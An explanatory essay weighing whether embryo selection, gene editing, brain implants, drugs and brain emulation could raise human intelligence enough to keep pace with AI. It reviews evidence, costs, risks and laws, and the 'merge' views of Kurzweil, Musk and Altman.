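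Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large store of British volunteers' genetic and health data. The siblings' "IQ" came from a short quiz on verbal and numerical reasoning, and a person who took it twice could get noticeably different results. The company therefore corrected for this noise to estimate how well its score predicts the underlying ability. If the quiz's reliability were 0.6, for example, dividing by it would turn a raw figure of 11.4% into 19%. This correction is standard, and parents care more about ability than about a quiz result. But a modest error in the reliability estimate would change the headline figure by several percentage points.

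Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. In 2026 the journal *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities* published a paper on a rival score, even though the paper's authors would not disclose their algorithm. According to the *Editor's Note*, one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless they did. That paper at least reports results for siblings in two samples. If the true figure for Nucleus were 11%, selecting from ten embryos would give a gain of between 5 and 6 points.

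A week before the new models came out, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. According to MeteoWeb, the watchdog reasoned that an average benefit across a large group does not show that a test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides can be right about the statistics, since a score that picks the better of two embryos 64% of the time raises the average but does not reliably identify the smartest. Karavani and colleagues found the same thing with height, which is easier to predict. In the large families they studied, whose children had grown up, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of families.

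The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) announced in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and should be used only in supervised research. Its full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), deals with disease. The society dismisses selection for intelligence as outside reproductive medicine and doesn't examine how well IQ can be predicted, so the opinion is poor evidence for or against the 19%. Some of its criticisms still apply to polygenic scores for IQ. Most of the data come from adults of western European origin, and the scores usually predict less well for everyone else. Genes also affect several traits at once, and MeteoWeb mentions research linking selection for success at school to a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

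Doctors and parents are already using embryo testing, although experts disagree about it. A fertility specialist in Beverly Hills told CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, that most patients who hear about the test want it. One woman who had spent about $10,000 on it wanted a healthy baby and treated the rest as interesting extra information. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reported for NPR that a second company, Herasight, also scores embryos for IQ.

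Whether enhancement can matter before AI overtakes people depends little on which of these estimates is correct. Even with a genetic score that perfectly captured the effects of common variants, one round of selection from ten embryos would give less than a third of the gain that counts as strong enhancement.

### Selecting more than once

Animal breeders get large changes by selecting in every generation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered doing the same with human cells in a laboratory. Scientists would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. They would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. No one would be born until the last round. Shulman and Bostrom thought a round might take six months or less, so ten generations of selection could fit into a few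 years.

Their table of possible gains assumed that predicted IQ varies among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That would require a score that captured all the additive effects of genes (those that add up), and those effects would have to account for half the variance of IQ. Nucleus's claimed accuracy gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the last column scales the figures down accordingly.

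| Selection | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom's table | Gain at Nucleus's claimed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| Best of 10, five rounds | under 65 | under 40 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | under 130 | under 80 |

The figures for repeated selection are upper limits, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. Starting from a single couple would use it up fastest and would also mean mating close relatives, which brings harmful recessive genes together. A programme would need several unrelated founders, so the child would be only distantly related to each of them, which many prospective parents would not want.

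The score also becomes less accurate with each round. Many of its variants are only markers that sit near the variant with the real effect. Cells shuffle their chromosomes each time they make eggs or sperm, which separates some markers from the variants that matter. Cattle breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and updating their scores. Scientists working with embryos in a dish couldn't do the same, because they would have no grown children to measure.

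### Choosing chromosomes and editing variants

A large gain may be possible without breeding many generations. A child receives one chromosome from each of the mother's 23 pairs and one from each of the father's. An embryo gets the better chromosome from some pairs and the worse one from others, so choosing among whole embryos is an inefficient way to collect good chromosomes. If a laboratory could choose the better chromosome from every pair in both parents, the expected gain would be roughly 24 points at Nucleus's claimed accuracy, or a little over 30 with a perfect common-variant score. The child would still inherit half its DNA from each parent. Nobody can yet select chromosomes this way, because it requires identifying each one without destroying it and then assembling the 46 chosen chromosomes in one working cell.

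Editing could go further than selection because it isn't limited to variants that the parents carry. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature*, Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that a fairly small number of edits to an embryo would greatly reduce the resulting person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, diabetes and depression. They wrote that such editing might become feasible within about three decades. Their calculations covered diseases and risk factors such as blood pressure, but not intelligence.

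Raising intelligence would take many more edits. A typical useful variant changes IQ by a small fraction of a point. If the average edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Every edit carries some risk of damage elsewhere in the genome. If that risk were one in a thousand, 250 edits would harm more than a fifth of the embryos.

Editing also requires geneticists to know which variant in a stretch of DNA affects IQ, and they often cannot tell it apart from its neighbours. Embryo selection does not require this, because the child inherits the whole stretch. Editing a variant that is merely inherited alongside the causal one would not raise the child's IQ but would still carry the risk of editing. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing "unsafe and unproven" in the title of their commentary on the paper by Visscher and colleagues.

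### The case for fifty points

Benson-Tilsen, who advocates genetic enhancement, estimates that the stronger methods could raise a child's expected IQ by about 50 points, to about 150 for a child of average parents. Roughly one person in 2,300 already scores that high. A few thousand such children would be far more talented as a group than the same number chosen by their schools. Once grown up and trained, they could plausibly make a difference to a hard research problem.

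The estimate depends on scores remaining valid far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the standard deviation of predicted IQ across the population is about 6.5 points. A predicted gain of 50 points is more than seven and a half standard deviations, which about one person in a hundred trillion would reach by chance, so probably no one has ever had such a score. The highest score in a sample of half a million people would be about 30 points above average, and too few people would score that high to test whether the prediction still holds there.

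People with an IQ of 150 got there through a mixture of common variants, rarer variants that the score misses, and circumstances. A child who got there through common variants alone would have a combination of genes unlike anyone else's. The formula adds up the variants' effects as if each were independent of the others. That is a good approximation among ordinary people, who each carry only some of the helpful variants, but it might fail in someone who had nearly all of them. For example, two variants that each help by making neurons slightly more excitable could together cause epilepsy.

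Better scores would make the assumption less extreme. If a score captured all the additive genetic variance, and this accounted for half the variance in IQ, a 50-point gain would be 4.7 standard deviations of the score. About one person in 800,000 would score that high by chance, or about 10,000 people alive today. So the safety of a 50-point gain depends partly on how much data geneticists collect before anyone attempts it.

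Animal breeding gives some support to the optimists. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 breed of chicken and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed averaged 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg, so selection had moved chickens far beyond their original range. But modern meat chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts. Breeders had dozens of generations in which to notice such problems and choose their next birds accordingly, while a laboratory that ran ten rounds of selection in a dish would not discover them until a child had them.

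### Algernon's law

Evolution also gives a reason to doubt that large gains in intelligence will come easily. If a simple change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection should have favored it long ago. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. In his version, any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The law is a strong reason to doubt that a single gene or pill could add 30 IQ points.

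In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the objection into a question that anyone proposing an enhancement should answer: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accepted that evolution had usually produced good results, and described three kinds of satisfactory answer.

The drawbacks of a larger brain may matter less than they once did. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when people often went hungry and is trivial now. A larger head also made birth more dangerous before surgeons could perform caesareans.

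People may also value traits that evolution did not select for. Evolution favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and a talent for mathematics may do little for that.

Alternatively, evolution may have been unable to raise intelligence further. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection is slow to remove one that lowers IQ by only a fraction of a point, so everyone carries some. Geneticists have found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants lower cognitive ability, and most people who carry these variants have no diagnosis. Natural selection already works against such variants, so the objection that evolution would already have made any beneficial change doesn't apply to repairing them. The average gain from repairing them would be small, however, because few people carry any one of these variants.

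Selection by polygenic score has a good chance of avoiding Algernon's law, which holds that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence would be a net evolutionary disadvantage. The change is not simple, because it combines thousands of variants that already exist in healthy people in ways that ordinary reproduction almost never produces. Siblings already differ by 10 IQ points or more without obvious harm to the cleverer one, and people with higher IQs live longer on average. But this evidence comes from within the normal range. If some helpful variants have remained uncommon because they do harm in combination, the harm would appear at the extremes that the stronger methods are meant to reach.

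### Making cells that can become a child

All the stronger methods share an unsolved problem, which is getting a cell's epigenetic marks right. These chemical marks are separate from the DNA sequence and control which genes are active. When the body makes eggs and sperm, it erases most of the marks and writes new ones. For about a hundred genes, it marks the mother's and father's copies differently, and an embryo needs one copy of each kind. Stem cells in a dish do not go through this process properly by themselves, and their marks tend to drift as they multiply. Even with an excellent genome, a cell with the wrong marks may produce no embryo, or a child with a serious disorder of growth or brain development.

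Benson-Tilsen regards this as a central obstacle too. Iterated selection requires the step in every round, to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. The step is also the obvious way to make editing safer. Scientists could edit many stem cells, read their DNA, discard any with damage and use only the best, but they would then have to turn the chosen cell into an egg or a sperm with the correct marks.

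Researchers have made viable eggs from stem cells in mice, though inefficiently. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan reported making eggs from the stem cells of male mice and fertilising them. The group transferred 630 embryos, and seven pups were born. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's group reported taking human stem cells through much of the process that erases epigenetic marks, and multiplying the resulting cells more than ten-billion-fold. These cells were early precursors of eggs and sperm and were not yet capable of fertilisation.

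Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used another method in 2025. The researchers replaced the nuclei of eggs with nuclei from human skin cells and got the eggs to discard half the chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for roughly six days, and all of those embryos had the wrong chromosomes. Hayashi told the *Guardian* the same year that usable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. He has a better record in the field than almost anyone, but his estimate was for the first usable cells, and proving that they produce healthy children would take longer.

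Direct editing of embryos has gone further and has a worse history. To try to protect against HIV, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited one gene in embryos that became three children, the first two born in 2018. The edits did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy. He later went to prison. Michael Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) found that the usual editing tool, which cuts both strands of the DNA, often caused human embryos to lose much or all of a chromosome. Newer tools change DNA letters without cutting both strands and are safer, but no one has shown that they can make hundreds of changes in a human embryo without serious damage.

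### What the law allows

No US federal law stops parents from choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ. ASRM's opinion guides doctors but does not bind them, and the advertising watchdog can only make recommendations about what Nucleus says. The UK does not permit clinics to select embryos for intelligence.

Governments treat editing much more strictly. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found policies on heritable editing in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a repeatedly renewed clause in its annual spending law to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British law also forbids fertility treatment with eggs or sperm made from stem cells.

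Investors have begun to fund embryo editing despite the bans. In 2025, new companies including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced research on editing embryos to prevent disease, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In May 2025, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which would prevent companies that complied from implanting edited embryos before 2035.

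## Brain implants, adult treatments and brain emulation

Enhancement treatments for adults could help people who already work on AI, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. The drugs and training programs that adults can already buy do very little. More ambitious treatments, such as editing genes in brain cells or connecting a million neurons to electronics, would have to change a brain that has finished developing, and they may take as long to perfect as a child takes to grow up.

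### Drugs and training

*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* cites surveys in which 10–20% of students used a drug to help them pass exams. Students usually choose methylphenidate or amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, or modafinil, which keeps people awake.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy people who had slept normally. Modafinil raised performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while amphetamine had no effect. Gains of that size on an IQ test would be about 2 and 3 points. But the studies measured abilities such as recall, attention and self-control shortly after a dose, so these figures probably overstate any effect on general intelligence.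 *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, a meta-analysis of 19 trials, gives a similar figure of 0.10 for single doses of modafinil.

The drugs may also make people work harder without making them think better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers a puzzle in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a knapsack's weight limit. On any of the three drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves than on placebo, but the sets they chose were worth less. People who had been above average tended to fall below it, apparently because they searched more randomly. This makes it less likely that stimulants would help leading researchers.

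Most brain training aims to improve working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one common exercise, the n-back task, a person watches a stream of letters and responds when a letter matches the one n places earlier. The computer raises n as the person improves. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses covering computer exercises, mindfulness, video games and physical exercise. Working memory improved by about a third of a standard deviation, and no method was clearly better than the others.

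Training working memory does not seem to raise IQ, even though people who do well on working memory tests also tend to have higher IQs. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the exercises they had practised, 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on abilities related to intelligence. In a randomised trial, *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, 55 people aged 50 to 64 did eight weeks of either n-back training or an easier version. The harder training produced no extra gain on other tests and no visible change in the brain.

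A weak treatment would still be valuable if it raised general ability and many people used it. If a pill added 7.5 IQ points and a random tenth of adults took it, the number of adults with IQs above 145 would rise by about 36%, because small shifts have large effects at the top of a normal distribution. No drug or exercise on the market has an effect close to that size.

### Why adult brains are harder to change

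In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen lists changes in the brain as reasons to expect less from treating adults. By adulthood, the brain has pruned many of the connections it made in childhood, makes few new neurons, and has surrounded some cells with nets of protein that help hold the existing connections in place. He adds that a growing brain can adjust to a genetic change because development has built-in ways to keep everything working together, whereas an adult brain has largely finished that process. The skull and the blood-brain barrier also make it hard to get drugs, cells or electrodes where they are needed.

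Adults may be able to regain some of the lost flexibility. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the protein nets in the visual cortex of adult rats, and the rats recovered a kind of adaptability that normally ends in youth. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also by Benson-Tilsen, suggests looking for a few signalling molecules that would switch on childlike learning in adults. He says he has not studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. The nets presumably have a purpose, and a brain that learned like a child's might also lose some of what it had already learned.

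Testing is also slow. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with high IQ by studying living people, but a researcher with a new brain treatment has to treat someone and wait. If the treatment makes new ways of thinking possible, the person may need a year or more to develop them. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help a person do mathematics. If each round of design, surgery and testing took two years, ten rounds would take 20 years, about as long as raising a child to adulthood.

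IQ tests are also too noisy to detect a small gain in one person. Even with a reliability of 0.9, the difference between two tests of the same person has a standard error of nearly 7 points. A trial would need about 80 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting an average gain of 3 points. A trial of that size is easy with a pill but very hard with brain surgery, where half the volunteers might need a sham operation. A handful of people would be enough to detect a gain of 30 points, but the first version of any treatment will probably have a small effect, and researchers need to detect it to know what to improve.

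Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave genetics for an adult enhancement programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which could run many experiments at once. Without such a programme, he expects methods for enhancing adults to take decades.

### Editing and adding brain cells

Gene editing in adults would target the same variants as the embryo methods. Doctors would send editing molecules into the brain, inside harmless viruses or tiny fat particles, and change as many variants in as many cells as they could. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This would count as strong enhancement, but he does not expect a typical patient to gain that much. Many of the relevant genes have their effect before birth or in childhood, and many cells would never receive the edits.

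Nobody has reported trying to raise an adult's intelligence by editing genes in the brain. The nearest treatments add one working gene to a small part of the brain. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one for a rare disorder that leaves children unable to make dopamine. Surgeons infuse a virus carrying the missing gene into the brain. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of changes across much of the cortex. An editing mistake in one adult neuron would matter far less than the same mistake in an embryo, which every cell of the child would inherit. But the brain also contains cells that divide, and a mistake in one of those could start a tumour.

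Surgeons could instead add neurons. In a trial that Viviane Tabar and colleagues published in 2025, 12 people with Parkinson's disease received dopamine-producing cells grown from stem cells. The higher dose was 2.7 million cells on each side of the brain. Some of the cells survived and produced dopamine, and the researchers attributed no serious side effects to them.

Benson-Tilsen imagines transplanting more than 100 million neurons, nearly twenty times as many as in that trial. The brain has about 86 billion, so 100 million would add only about 0.1%. The new neurons would have to be unusually useful, and nobody knows how to arrange them to achieve that. In Parkinson's patients, the new cells can release the chemical the patients need from almost anywhere in the right region, but cells for thinking would need the right connections. Benson-Tilsen notes that thinking may also depend more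 on communication between distant regions than on the number of neurons.

### What an electrode reads and writes

When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. An electrode can detect the pulse from about a tenth of a millimetre away. The implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads that are much thinner than a hair, according to Fintool. A robot inserts the threads into the part of the brain that controls hand and arm movements. The patient tries to move a hand, and software turns the firing into movement of a cursor. The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum, like a polygenic score:

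v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here v is the cursor's speed in one direction, r is how often the neurons near an electrode fire, and w is a weight the software learned while the patient tried to follow a target. The weights go out of date as the signals drift, so patients have had to spend about ten minutes a day recalibrating the system. Neuralink trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, and some patients now need only ten minutes a week, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

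An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants stimulate the nerve of the inner ear this way and let many deaf people understand speech. Stimulating the cortex usually produces much cruder effects, such as a flash of light or a tingling hand. Giving someone a skill or a belief this way would require knowing how the brain stores it. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this storage method the brain's "data format" and says that scientists are still far from decoding it. It adds in a footnote that partly decoding the format might give AI researchers useful ideas before biologists could finish the work.

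### How good the implants are

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). By November 2026 it had more than 30. That month the company announced that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the evidence for a licence. The device is still experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and the trial is for people with the paralysing disease ALS. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives a follow-up period of 24 months, so full results could not arrive before the end of 2028.

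The company measures cursor control in bits per second. In a typical test, the patient has to select one highlighted square after another on a grid:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

N is the number of squares, C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and t is the time in seconds. With 900 squares, each correct selection is worth 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second, set by a patient it calls P15, would equal 69 correct selections a minute on a grid that size. The previous record was 10.39 bits per second, and the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has exceeded nine.

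Neuralink's published results, as reported by Tesla Mag, say that people without disabilities average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Neuralink claims that P15 does better than most of them. Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, and that the figures come from Neuralink itself. Even if the comparison is fair, P15 has only become slightly faster than average at pointing. That is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move, but an able-bodied mathematician would have to undergo brain surgery for almost no improvement over a mouse.

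Speech implants show the same gap. One participant produced 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). This is remarkable for a person who cannot speak, but ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Neuralink's engineers also let a participant give silent instructions to the AI agent Grok, which operated the computer. Here the added ability comes from Grok, and an able-bodied person could get it by typing.

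Surgery has improved since the first operation. McGill writes in *2026 Annual Report* that up to 85% of the threads moved out of place in the early phase. The company then changed its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says it has recorded no serious harm from the device.

Neuralink's rivals are trying to avoid opening the skull or damaging brain tissue. Synchron puts its device in a blood vessel. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, started with $252 million to develop links that use molecules and ultrasound, and says it thinks of the work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million for another ultrasound device.

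Ultrasound can cover far more of the brain than electrodes can. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. It also describes a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, which the company made through the skull. But this method follows blood flow, which takes seconds to respond when neurons fire. It might reveal what someone is looking at or roughly what they are thinking about, but it is far too slow to follow individual pulses from neurons. Aleph's image shows only blood vessels, so the company has yet to demonstrate that it can read brain activity this way.

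### A million connections

A much larger implant might improve thinking itself. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between regions, compared with a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen infers that long-distance communication is important to intelligence, and suggests adding more by connecting distant regions through electrodes. The designers might not need to understand the signals, because the neurons at each end could learn to use the new connections as they learned to use the natural ones.

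He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. The million figure is a guess, since nobody has tried that many. It is about half a percent of the roughly 200 million fibres in the brain's largest natural bundle, which connects its two halves. It is equally uncertain whether an adult brain could make good use of a million new connections.

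Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million takes about ten doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s, and at that pace ten doublings would take until the 2090s. Neuralink plans to go much faster. According to McGill, the company is aiming for more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. If it met those targets and kept up the pace, it would reach a million in about 2032. However, McGill also reports that patients still had the 1,024-electrode version, and a plan for a device is weak evidence of when surgeons will implant it in healthy people.

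Benson-Tilsen also points out that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. For a patient with paralysis, gaining control of a computer can be worth losing a few thousand neurons. With a million electrodes, the same rate of damage might cancel out the benefit. Electrodes also don't carry the chemical signals that pass back across a natural connection between neurons, which may be important for learning.

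Connecting two people's brains might need only thousands of electrodes, so it could be possible much sooner. The two people might be able to share half-formed ideas that neither could put into words. But Benson-Tilsen himself doubts that this would make them much better at philosophical problems, and good researchers can already exchange ideas by talking.

### Ten bits per second

An implant that merely delivered more data would be no better than another screen, so Bostrom's objection about the eyes applies to the common idea that implants will let people absorb knowledge straight from a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree on their website, and add that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are similarly hard to improve on for getting information out of the brain.

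*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2025 paper in *Neuron* by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour is limited to conveying about 10 bits per second. A fast typist presses ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The paper also considers a man who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded after studying it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so he had taken in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Expert players of fast video games had similar rates.

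The senses collect something like a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of this. Zheng and Meister suggested that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. They predicted that someone with a Neuralink implant would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so they could use a telephone instead.

Neuralink's newest record is close to this prediction, but the comparison is imperfect. Every square in the grid test is equally likely, so the test measures how quickly someone can point to a square the computer has already chosen. Speech is a better comparison, and 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method.

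Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* that the brain as a whole works much faster than this. Walking over rough ground or catching a ball requires constant adjustment of many muscles, and Zheng and Meister's examples leave most of that out. The reply is persuasive about the brain, but it supports the case for implants less than it might seem to, because a person cannot easily use the circuits that keep them upright to write a proof. The original estimate could still be about right for deliberate thought.

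Paradromics, another implant company, advertises more than 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rates in Neuralink's trials. It got this figure by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from activity in the hearing part of the brain. Electrodes can therefore collect much more than 10 bits per second, since sensory areas contain far more information than an animal acts on, but the result doesn't show that a person could make decisions any faster.

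A low rate of output also doesn't mean that people can have little control. A one-bit answer can take someone a year to work out, and Ashby's point about the plumbers was that a small selection can start a much larger one. The 10-bit limit is a strong argument against implants that only speed up the exchange between a person and a computer. It is a much weaker argument against implants that connect one part of the brain to another, because those might change how well someone thinks without making them communicate any faster.

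### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Brain emulation would replace biology altogether. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, reviewed progress since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Researchers have become much better at mapping small brains but are still far from mapping a human one.

Scanning a brain destroys it. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes, and software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another group mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of a whole brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes of storage. The 2025 report put recent costs for young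 zebrafish at around $100 per neuron, at which a human brain would cost over $8 trillion. Newer methods swell the tissue in a gel so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections, which may greatly reduce the cost.

A wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known most of its wiring since 1986, but nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a fruit fly model that gave every neuron the same simple rules, and it worked better than many people expected. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions about feeding and grooming. But these results cover only a few reflexes,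 and the model does not learn.

Learning may be the hardest part of brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen says that scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds. Those slower processes include many of the changes by which a brain learns. An emulation without them might answer a question but not remember it afterwards. Researchers would also need recordings of living brains to check their models against, and the 2025 report treats the shortage of such data as a bigger obstacle than computing power.

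The computing power required depends on how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ operations per second for a model of simple firing neurons, and 10²² for one that includes the electrical activity within each cell. The largest supercomputers have passed the first figure. In November 2025, a team including the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from general data about mice, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

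Forecasts for brain emulation vary widely. A reader of the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cited the prediction site Manifold, where traders put the chance of brain emulation by 2039 at 48%. Another replied that such long-range markets are weak evidence because traders prefer to bet on questions that pay out soon. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would work eventually but expects it to take longer than genetic enhancement.

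### When the enhanced person is a program

A successful emulation would be both an enhanced human and a machine. It would have a person's memories and perhaps their character, but its owner could copy it, run it faster and edit it. A thousand copies of a good alignment researcher, working at ten times human speed, could do ten thousand years of work in a year. Emulation is therefore the only method in this section that might let something human in origin keep pace with AI for a long time, though it would not let people who remained biological do so.

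The copy might also have different values from the original. Benson-Tilsen expects the deeper parts of the brain, which play a large role in motivation, to be harder to model than the cortex because their structure is more varied. Engineers might fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation perform well. The result could be a very capable mind that reasoned like the original person but cared about different things, which is close to the problem alignment researchers face with AI.

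Partial progress toward emulation could also be dangerous. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns so quickly from so few examples before they could copy an individual, AI companies could immediately use the learning method in systems without a scanned person's memories or motives. Bostrom warned about this in *Superintelligence*, and Benson-Tilsen considers it one of the main reasons not to pursue emulation. The learning method would also supply the ability he thinks current AI lacks. Most recent progress in AI has come from larger models and better training, with little help from maps of brains, so the danger may be smaller than it sounds. It would be greatest if present methods stalled, which is also when people would have the most time to attempt an emulation.

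## Whether people working with AI could keep pace with it

People can benefit from AI by using it, without an implant or a better genome. Some conclude that humans and machines are not really in a race, since each improvement in AI also raises what people can do with it, and that the two will eventually merge. Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued along these lines, though they mean different things by merging.

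### What the advocates have in mind

Kurzweil kept to his old timetable in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects human-level AI by 2029, tiny robots linking the cortex to outside computers in the 2030s, and a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045. He counts the resulting intelligence as human because it grows out of a person, although he said in 2001 that the biological part would eventually be trivial.

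Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 partly to help people keep pace with AI. When the company presented its first device in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link between brains and computers would let them keep up. He gave the same long-term aim in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and suggested that a fast AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. Deliberate thought appears to be limited to about 10 bits per second, which counts against the idea that a faster link would let people keep up.

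Musk has a better argument about motives. He says the thinking cortex already spends most of its effort satisfying the older, simpler parts of the brain, which supply the drives, and AI could be a third layer that serves both. The brain does show that a cleverer system can serve a less clever one, at least when evolution has built both into one body that lives or dies as a whole. An AI's survival isn't tied to its user's in this way, and making it serve people anyway is the alignment problem.

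In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he wanted a single team whose members all care about each other. He thought merging with AI was probably the best outcome available to people, who might otherwise serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. He was open to different forms of merging, including electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot.

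Altman thought the merge had already begun. As evidence, he wrote that phones tell people what to do, that feeds decide how they feel, and that he had found himself badly addicted to the internet. These examples count against his claim, because they show machines influencing people and give no sign that anyone became more capable. In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) objected at the time that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring us with them.

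Altman has since sounded calmer, writing in a later essay that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his brain-interface company, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). That May he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this post with the 2017 essay.

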